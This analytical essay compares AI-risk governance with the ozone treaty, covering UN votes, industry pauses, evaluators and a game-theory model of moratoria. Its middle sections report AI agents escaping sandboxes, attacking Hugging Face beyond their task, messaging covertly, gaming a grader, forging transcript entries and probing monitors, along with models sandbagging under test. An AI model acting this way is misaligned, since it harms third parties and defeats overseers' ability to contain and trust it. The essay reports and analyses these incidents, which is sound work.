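No government has treated AI scientists as the US government treated Linus Pauling or Robert Oppenheimer. No AI scientist is known to have lost a passport or security clearance for signing a letter, and the UN panel includes a Google DeepMind executive. Governments invite the best-known critics to summits and put them in charge of reports. But the Trump administration has mostly overruled or ignored these critics, as the Reagan administration at first did with the ozone chemists.

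The resemblance is limited, because opponents of the ozone treaty inside the Reagan administration complained about its cost to business, but none of them saw refrigeration as a contest with Moscow. At the UN, the American representative objected to regulating technologies that will "determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Evidence that regulation costs little will not persuade an official who thinks about AI in that way. His reasoning is closer to that of 1946, when each superpower feared that the other would gain from any restraint.

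The ozone scientists also had allies who ran the American side of the negotiations. On AI, the diplomats are delivering the objections. Some officials may privately disagree, and the reversal over British testing suggests that somebody in Washington argued for it, but no AI counterpart of Benedick or Shultz has appeared in public.

America's isolation matters less than the vote of 117 to 2 suggests. If the UN panel's figures are right, the countries that voted in favour, excluding China, have at most about a tenth of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. That gives them much less leverage over the United States than it had over reluctant Europeans in 1987, when it pressed them to accept a stricter Montreal Protocol.

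### What China says it wants

China presents itself as the supporter of international rules. In November 2025 Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which he said could set rules for governing AI and make it a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials have suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports Xi's remarks, which the official news agency Xinhua published.

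Chinese leaders speak mostly about access to AI rather than catastrophe. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices, as The Daily Jagran (2026) reported. He promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, China's representative asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". None of this would limit how powerful AI systems may become, and giving away capable models could make some dangers worse.

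China has also accepted, at least on paper, that people might lose control of AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, issued in October 2023, calls for risk-based testing and for developers to keep AI under human control at all times. A Chinese official could cite the initiative in support of the red lines, but it does not commit China to inspections or to stopping any project. China's vote for the panel shows that it wants the UN to have a role in AI, which suits its hope of leading the developing world, but it does not show that China would sign what the scientists are asking for.

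### How far the scientists have got

On the four-step measure of leverage, AI scientists clearly have access. They have more than Pugwash did in most years, because several of them now advise governments through a UN body, whereas Pugwash scientists usually had to hope that someone they knew would be appointed science adviser.

AI also has a regular place on the international agenda. The UN panel's next annual report is due to go to a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. But governments agreed to set up the panel and the dialogue a year before the Red Lines call and the superintelligence statement, so neither can have caused that decision. Earlier work by scientists, such as the interim safety report of May 2024, may have helped.

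There is little evidence that the statements achieved the remaining two steps. No binding international rule is known to contain wording from any of the four statements. Companies have changed how they test and contain their models since the break-ins of 2026, but they already had strong reasons to do so before 400 scientists wrote to them. The letter's third proposal is the most likely to show an effect, because no developer would publish every containment failure merely to protect its reputation. If companies start reporting failures to an international registry, the scientists could reasonably claim some of the credit.

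Everything known so far comes from speeches, votes, news reports and the campaigns' own accounts. These sources don't show whether any official in Washington or Beijing has changed a draft because of something Bengio's colleagues wrote, or has even read their work. Historians needed access to Soviet archives, which came decades later, to trace how American arguments about missile defence reached Moscow.

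## Does AI risk have evidence as persuasive as the ozone hole?

Officials who distrusted the ozone chemists could verify the Antarctic hole because British, Japanese and American instruments had all recorded it independently of DuPont. AI scientists had little evidence from outside laboratory tests until the summer of 2026, when several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. How far those disclosures should persuade a sceptic depends on whether anyone can measure the danger, whether outsiders can repeat the measurement, whether the evidence links harm to a cause, and whether experts agree on what it implies.

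### The July breach

In early July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that carry out a task by themselves. It intended each one to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. To find out what the models could do, it ran them with weaker safeguards than its products have.

The sandboxes did not contain the agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies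 how to control AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Over the next week, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The reason seems trivial. The test's designers had accidentally included some impossible tasks, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the right answers. But they had read that the grader would also check how they got the answers, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test apparently had no such check,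 so the agents could have handed in the answers they already had.

Nobody told them to attack anyone outside the test. Some joined in even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was beyond their task, and one called it "arguably unauthorized". Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* reports that a minority refused, some on ethical grounds.

Anthropic also disclosed that its model Claude had gained access to outside organisations in three tests, and blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner about internet access (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*). Meta and Google later reported autonomous hacking incidents, according to dpa-AFX.

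So AI systems under test can act against outsiders without orders, cooperate for days while doing it, and escape their developer's notice. Before July, a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that any of this would happen outside a contrived experiment. The incidents do not show that AI could cause human extinction, or that it would. The agents were trying to score well on a test, and no one is known to have suffered physical harm. The attack on Hugging Face wound down when many of the agents' runs ended and the company cut off their access.

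### Forty-four incidents, or tens of thousands

Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, each equal to a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. A reading of 200 means the same amount of ozone in Antarctica as in Switzerland. This shared unit let Joseph Farman's team compare readings taken decades apart.

AI incidents have no standard unit of measurement. METR documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shared a news report of tens of thousands of incidents at the leading companies, most with no known effect in the real world (Marcus 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*). The number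 of incidents can hardly have grown several hundredfold in between, so the two counts must cover different things. Without a shared definition, nobody can tell whether the problem is getting worse.

OpenAI has published data closer to Farman's series. It found that agents probed forbidden parts of its systems and sent each other unauthorised messages more and more often during a training run that contributed to the model behind the breach. This is useful evidence, but it covers only one run at one company. OpenAI also found the cases using an AI monitor that it had improved with hindsight.

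Measuring what models can do has also become harder. The Decoder reported in May that METR could barely measure Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, with its existing tests. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the same model could carry out a complete attack on a network, but assumed that only weak, unprotected networks would be at risk at first. Two months later, another company's agents got inside Hugging Face. The institute's assessment was not exactly wrong, since it concerned a different model, but it soon stopped being reassuring.

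A further difficulty, with no parallel in the ozone case, is that some AI models can tell when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn in the Singapore Consensus that a model may understate its abilities or conceal that its aims differ from its developer's. They also warn that developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, and that people struggle to verify the supervision. In July the agents tampered with the evidence itself, planting false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. These forgeries were all small trials and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out better ones.

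### Who holds the records

Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, gave the first public evidence of it on 16 July, when it announced that it had detected an AI-driven attack. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents. Hugging Face later counted more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. When an AI system damages someone else's property, the owner has records that the developer doesn't control, and such records are the nearest AI has come to an independent measurement.

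But the victim saw only the last stage of the incident. Agents had begun leaving one another messages in May, during training. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this late that month, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and that nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed.

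The investigators from METR and Redwood had more access than outsiders usually get. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine of its researchers and read raw records of the agents' reasoning. They took no fee, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. But the seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI left out three that matter a great deal for judging the danger: whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

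They also could not run the main model involved in the incident, because OpenAI had encrypted it and restricted access afterwards. That was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out repeating the experiment. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the work to AI agents whose judgement they described as often unreliable. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the breach.

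OpenAI had the right to remove confidential information from the published text. The investigators write that, apart from what they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit in a footnote that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected how they drafted and edited the text. Farman never faced that pressure, because he could go on measuring ozone whatever the chemical industry thought of him.

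METR depends on the companies but has still criticized one of them. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated AI research, METR (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case, partly because it relied on a staff survey that showed little about the overall risk. But in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment involving several companies, METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, which a government would want when deciding whom to regulate.

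Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, comes closest to the public agencies that measured ozone. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests powerful models. But it depends on companies to hand over their models, and in 2026 it also needed Washington's consent. The Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities had judged them secure, and Anthropic did not share the latest version of Mythos with the institute. The administration dropped this policy in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. When a reporter asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

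Two days before news of that reversal, a new US task force on AI said developers must report security incidents, according to Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. If Washington enforces the requirement, at least one government will have a record of such incidents that does not depend on what companies choose to publish.

### Evaluators inside the companies

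In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to let "embedded evaluators" work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has mostly done so for METR. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block what METR publishes. It may ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, but METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

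Anthropic's first choice for the job, the consultancy Accenture, was less reassuring. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they have other significant business with.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. METR's first study covers misbehaviour in one large training run. Apollo gets four months and cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce gets six weeks and may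 not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That exclusion is serious because an internal model drove the July breach. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the agreements a retreat. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reprinted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, remaining employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators, who need those conversations to learn what to ask for.

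### Bad engineering or early loss of control?

Yann LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incidents. He called them "totally preventable" in an interview described in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes. The record mostly supports him on this. OpenAI missed warnings, and according to a heading in its technical report, the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, made much the same point more gently, saying that engineers sometimes make mistakes.

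LeCun also said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which is much harder to defend. OpenAI had asked them to attack particular pieces of test software. Some of them recognised that Hugging Face was outside that task and attacked it anyway. A better sandbox would have stopped them but would not have changed what they were trying to do. They did not need malice to do this. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is reassuring about its motive, but less reassuring about how an agent will behave when someone sets it another difficult task.

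Yoshua Bengio called the breach a "wake-up call" in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. He wrote that researchers had already seen models cheat and deceive in controlled tests, and that he expects more such attacks if development continues as it is. Geoffrey Hinton signed the October letter on containment, which predicts far more damaging incidents unless companies change how they build and run their models. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

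Both camps want stronger sandboxes and disagree mainly about what will happen once they are in place. LeCun treats containment as ordinary engineering that competent people can get right, while Bengio expects models to get better at defeating it. The July breach cannot settle this, because the failure of a bad sandbox shows little about how a good one would perform. If companies adopt strict containment and the break-ins stop even as models improve, LeCun's view will look much stronger, and if they continue, Bengio's will. An early sign is mixed. In October METR announced that two people had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found a number of new weaknesses. The repairs are evidently unfinished, although skilled humans looking for holes are a harder test than most agents have posed so far.

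Other critics think both camps dwell too much on the machines. Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argues that calling an agent reckless shifts blame from the company that built and failed to contain it. People who ask about the model's intentions tend to prescribe more alignment research, while those who ask what the company did prescribe testing duties, incident reports and liability. A government can do both, and it can make a company pay for damage without first deciding whether software has intentions.

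Social Europe goes further and denies that the agents had any goals of their own, since they broke out to complete an assigned task. One test it proposes for real agency is whether an agent can refuse a task because of its own values. The agents that declined to join the attack count somewhat against this view, though they refused the break-in rather than the task itself. An agent that will break into a stranger's servers to serve someone else's goal is dangerous whether or not it could form goals of its own.

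OpenAI says that agents that cheated in training received high rewards, which reinforced the habit, and that this "may have contributed" to what they did in July. That explanation is plausible, and researchers could test it by training a similar model without those rewards and seeing whether it behaves better. But only someone with OpenAI's data and computing power could run that experiment, and the outside investigators had agreed not to look into training.

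Even a confirmed cause would explain only the first part of the danger that worries Bengio most. In the ozone case, each step had its own evidence. Chemists had measured the reactions in laboratories, several agencies had recorded ozone levels in the atmosphere, and doctors knew that ultraviolet light causes skin cancer. To get from the July breach to human extinction, models would have to become vastly more capable and keep pursuing goals nobody approved, and people would have to be unable to stop them. So far, only argument supports these steps. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. Many people share that intuition, and it may be correct, but a sceptic cannot yet test it by measurement.

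### How far apart the experts are

AI researchers disagree widely about those later links. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-term effects of advanced AI would be human extinction or something similarly bad. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

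The Forecasting Research Institute tried to narrow the gap the same year by having people who were worried about AI discuss it at length with sceptics. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20 per cent, some 200 times the sceptics' median of about 0.1 per cent. By comparison, the drop in predicted ozone loss that helped stall American policy in the early 1980s was at most eightfold.

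Both sets of answers predate the 2026 incidents, so opinion may have changed since. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking the US government to help limit the speed of AI development. They warned of "a real risk" that development could outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. Their alarm deserves some weight because they see more of the unpublished evidence than anyone else. But only people who agree with a letter sign it, and outsiders cannot check what the signatories have seen.

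The UN panel's members were more restrained in September. A reporter asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who wrote that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times. Maria Ressa complained that people talk as if the risk must be either killer robots or nothing. Bengio's distinction between knowledge and extrapolation fits the July breach. Scientists know that agents broke into another company's systems without orders. They can only extrapolate that more capable agents would one day do something nobody could recover from, and Bengio acknowledged that experts still disagree about that.

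### Would less proof be enough?

Campaigners can fairly reply that governments did not wait for certainty about ozone either. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed what caused the Antarctic hole, and the United States restricted aerosols before anyone had observed any ozone loss. Perhaps, then, AI scientists are holding themselves to too high a standard of evidence.

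The objection is partly right. Although the cause of the hole was still unsettled in 1987, a large international assessment already supported the broader claim that continued growth in CFCs would deplete ozone worldwide. The fear of losing control of AI has less support than that in 2026. But the cuts were also so cheap that governments didn't need much certainty. The EPA estimated that the United States would gain about 65 times what it spent even if no other country followed. An official who accepted that ratio should have supported the cuts even if he thought the chemists had only a one in fifty chance of being right.

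The same reasoning leads to different conclusions about different AI policies. Strict containment and compulsory incident reporting address something that has already happened several times, and they cost little compared with the damage from letting agents loose in other people's servers. The evidence from July justifies both, even for someone who agrees with LeCun about everything else. A prohibition on superintelligence depends on the extrapolated part of the argument, and there is no accepted estimate of its cost.

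Supporters of a prohibition can answer that extinction would be so bad that even a tiny probability of it justifies almost any sacrifice. Even the sceptics' 0.1 per cent, multiplied by eight billion people, comes to eight million expected deaths. The argument is serious and the arithmetic is correct, but the same reasoning applies equally to small chances that a prohibition leads to disaster, for example by leaving AI development to a less careful government or delaying a treatment for some future pandemic. The decision then depends on estimates of tiny probabilities that the two sides don't share, and an official who never trusted the 0.1 per cent has no reason to accept the eight million deaths calculated from it.

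The Vienna Convention, an agreement to gather evidence on ozone, came two years before the Montreal Protocol, the agreement to make cuts. The international register of containment failures proposed in the October letter would be a similar first step for AI. It would give scientists a common definition and a series of comparable figures, both of which they lack, and a government could support it while rejecting every other claim that Bengio makes.

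## Who could slow AI development, and what would it cost them?

A company could report its containment failures without slowing its research. The larger demands, from a pause to a ban on superintelligence, require someone to stop or postpone work, but most of the scientists making these demands don't do that work themselves. The biologists who called for a pause in 1974 ran the laboratories it affected, and one public agency funded most of the research. A handful of companies conduct frontier AI research, with executives deciding what to train and investors and customers supplying the money. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, write that these AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations.

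### What employees can do

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, but no leading developer is known to have stopped. Few of the famous signatories, unlike Berg and his colleagues, were running the work they wanted stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, four months later.

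"Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 2026, came from employees who train frontier models. It had 1,134 signatories at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and about 200 more signed later. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories fear that AI systems will soon do much of the research needed to build their own successors.

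The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier" if that ever becomes necessary. It does not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Each company expects to lose ground to less careful rivals if it slows down alone. Agreeing to slow down together is also difficult, because competitors who jointly hold back a product may break antitrust law, a problem that one of the OpenAI signatories raised.

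Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, had proposed something similar 14 months earlier. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default. They distinguish an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop AI development everywhere, from a "Halt", the decision to use it, and argue that even people who see no need for a Halt should want the Off Switch. In their letter, the employees ask for something close to an Off Switch but take no position on a Halt.

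That restraint helped to attract signatures, as the Red Lines campaign's vagueness had. Nate Soares, also of the institute, complained that the letter understates the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, they would close it at once. The blogger thezvi replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories.

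He also cites a rough count in which about 10 per cent of employees at Anthropic, 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and DeepMind had signed by the first evening. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and include many people outside research, so support among researchers was probably higher. But the signatories did not threaten to stop work, the one thing they could do without anyone's permission. At Meta the chief scientist signed, while the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, kept arguing for rapid development.

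### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped some work that summer after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Much of the stopped work was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The restart date for OpenAI's largest run comes from its September post *Path to Astra*.

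| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | Resumed case by case after the July breach |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, after another escape in September | 11 days, until 1 October |
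| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | No end date given |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still closed at the end of August |

The companies' leaders decided on all of these pauses, and no outsider is known to have checked them. When OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August because of the model's hacking ability, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had paused to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI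 testing following autonomous hacks* dates that move to early April, so the July incidents cannot have caused it.

Better sandboxes will not deal with every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

Six months before its pause in August, Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The two decisions concern pauses of very different lengths, so they are less inconsistent than they look. Suppose that some ability of the leading models doubles every four months. A company that stops for two weeks while its rivals continue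 will find them about 8 per cent ahead, and one that stops for six months will find them ahead by a factor of 2.8. A company can accept the first delay to repair a sandbox, but it is unlikely to accept the second without knowing that its rivals have stopped too.

The US government has also kept finished AI models off the market. Nolan writes that in the two months before the employees' letter, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. The administration did this with few published rules, even though it rejects "globalist regulation". It controlled the models' release but not their training, and the July breach involved a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

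### What a slowdown would cost

CFCs accounted for about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in the late 1980s, so the company could have stopped selling them and lost little revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic sell almost nothing except access to their models. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have other businesses, but they have committed heavily to AI. Together they planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, 77 per cent more than the year before. Most of that pays for data centres and the chips inside them.

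During a pause in training, the same data centres could keep running existing models for customers, so not all of this money would be wasted. Investors would lose the returns they expect from better models. *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (Onmanorama, 2026) reports that investors were already uneasy about cash burn and rising debt in November, and a company that has borrowed against future growth could not easily withstand a long delay. Lenders who lost confidence could also slow AI development, even if they had no concern for safety. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, has invested in many of its own customers and guaranteed some of their leases, so a slump could spread quickly.

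Smaller precautions are much cheaper. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of models in training and testing uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models themselves, which adds about $20 to every $100 spent running them. The company says the wider security work involved "great cost and delays" but gives no total. The 20 per cent estimate is one of the few published cost figures for a safety measure at a frontier developer, and the expense has evidently not stopped OpenAI from competing.

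### Is there a substitute for a frontier model?

Developers could build narrower systems instead of frontier models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, which is very useful to biologists, and it cannot break into computers. But most customers pay for a frontier model because it can do many different tasks, such as writing software and summarising contracts. Narrow tools would replace only part of that, and developers would have to build each one.

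Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop a more general alternative that he calls Scientist AI. It would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and could estimate whether an action proposed by another AI system was likely to cause harm. If it worked, researchers could have much of the intelligence without the independent action that makes agents hard to control. No system of this kind is known to match the leading models. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* likewise calls for "controllable AI tools", but this is a goal rather than a product companies can buy.

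AI developers also face a commercial obstacle that DuPont did not. A new coolant could spare the ozone layer and still do the same job, because the old coolant's usefulness did not depend on destroying ozone. Companies buy AI agents because they can act for hours without supervision, and much of the danger comes from that same ability. An AI that only gives advice might be safer but sell less well than one that does the work.

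Better containment is closer to being ready. Like the weakened bacteria of the 1970s, it lets researchers continue while making an escape less likely, but AI agents, unlike bacteria, can search for a way out. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, The Tribune reports, though OpenAI says it found no easy route that would also have hidden them from its monitors. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression program used by much of the web, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI repaired what the agents found before it resumed training. It will have to repeat the exercise with each stronger model, because each will also be better at finding flaws.

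### Looking for a DuPont

In September 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development and stricter safety measures, while Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted investment and rapid development to continue, according to Mediafax. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators within companies, coordination across the industry and eventually cooperation between countries, ANI reported. OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules a few days earlier, according to Reuters. This looks like DuPont's break with the rest of the chemical industry in 1986.

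Some of DuPont's reasons do apply to AI companies. DuPont expected strict American rules anyway and preferred an international agreement that also bound its foreign competitors. AI companies similarly worry about Chinese rivals, and after that summer's improvised restrictions they may well prefer a predictable law to an official who can delay a product without explaining why.

AI companies lack DuPont's main commercial reason for accepting a ban, because none of them has a safer and more profitable product to sell in place of the current one. They would also be giving up a product whose sales are still growing fast, whereas DuPont's was mature.

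Anthropic asked for a slowdown and Meta's chief executive resisted one, even though a slowdown should cost Meta less because it earns its money from advertising. Sincere fear may explain part of the difference, since people worried about AI founded Anthropic. Competitive position may also explain some of it, because a company near the front has less to lose from a rule that holds everyone in place than one trying to catch up.

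Nvidia has a simpler interest, because it sells chips to nearly all of these companies. Engadget's *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO* notes that Huang, then its chief executive, argued against more regulation. He also had unusual access to the president. In August he took a call from Donald Trump on stage during a discussion of AI safety and regulation, and Trump told him, "I'm with you all the way", according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia live updates* (2026). Huang resigned over a personal scandal on 12 November, and the opponents of AI rules lost an ally. His successor will have the same commercial interest but may not be as close to Trump.

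In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to Forbes and the Associated Press. The promises are voluntary and none requires a company to slow down, which is probably why Meta and Nvidia could sign alongside Anthropic. The accord is a poor substitute for binding rules, and companies that do not want such rules can cite it as evidence that the industry is already dealing with the problem.

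Critics suspect that the companies asking for rules want protection from competitors. They point to models with open weights, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer. In July, leading AI companies signed a letter in favour of such models, but Anthropic did not. Willison writes that Anthropic, in its own statement, denied ever having advocated a ban but called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. Such a crackdown might keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would also stop rivals from cheaply copying Anthropic's product.

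*Mutually Assured Deregulation* makes nearly the opposite accusation, that technology companies profit from having no rules and use fear of China to avoid them. It quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". Both accusations could be true of the same company at different times, because a developer may prefer freedom while it is racing for the lead and regulation once it is ahead.

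However, a rule can be good even if its supporters gain from it. DuPont expected to make money from the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer still benefited. It is more useful to ask whom a proposed rule would hold back. A limit on the most powerful models would hold back the leaders and let others catch up, so it would be an odd way for a leader to protect itself. An expensive licence for every developer would mostly hurt small competitors. "Pacing the Frontier" sounds like a proposal to limit the most powerful models, but its signatories have not said what the tools would be.

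### When would a country gain by stopping?

The United States could expect to gain from cutting CFCs even if nobody else did. Roussel and colleagues ask when the same would hold for a moratorium on superintelligence. They model a contest between two countries, each of which either races or pauses. Five quantities determine what each should do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leading country's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
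- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does just as well, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, uses the value of a safe victory as its unit, so C = 2 means that the disaster is twice as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and how. The larger it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.
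- The safety level, s, is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which means a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the racing country wins.

A country that races while the other pauses gains a speed advantage, B, equal to (1 − s)/σ. Let L be the country's chance of losing when both do the same thing. If its rival pauses, it should pause too when

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

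If its rival races, it should still pause when

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

If two countries are equally advanced, L is 0.5. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, B is 1.5 and the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both countries race whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause if it could count on the other to pause, but would race otherwise. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, as the United States could with CFCs. When one country is far ahead, the leader can also pause out of caution while the follower races to overtake it.

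Anyone who believes in a 15 per cent chance of human extinction will easily put C above 8.9, since few prizes are worth even a ninth as much as everyone's lives. So although Roussel and colleagues call C the key variable, the disagreement is mostly about whether the risk is as high as 15 per cent. They based that figure partly on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary enormously. If the risk is 1 per cent and racing still brings the same gain in speed, the first threshold rises from 1.6 to about 38. At 0.1 per cent, the figure given by the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, it rises to nearly 390.

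The model itself produces a much smaller rise, to about 4, because it assumes that a country gains speed only by skipping precautions. Under that assumption, a lower risk also means a smaller gain from racing. The assumption is plausible when a company skips tests, but much less plausible for a moratorium, which would also stop work that sceptics consider safe.

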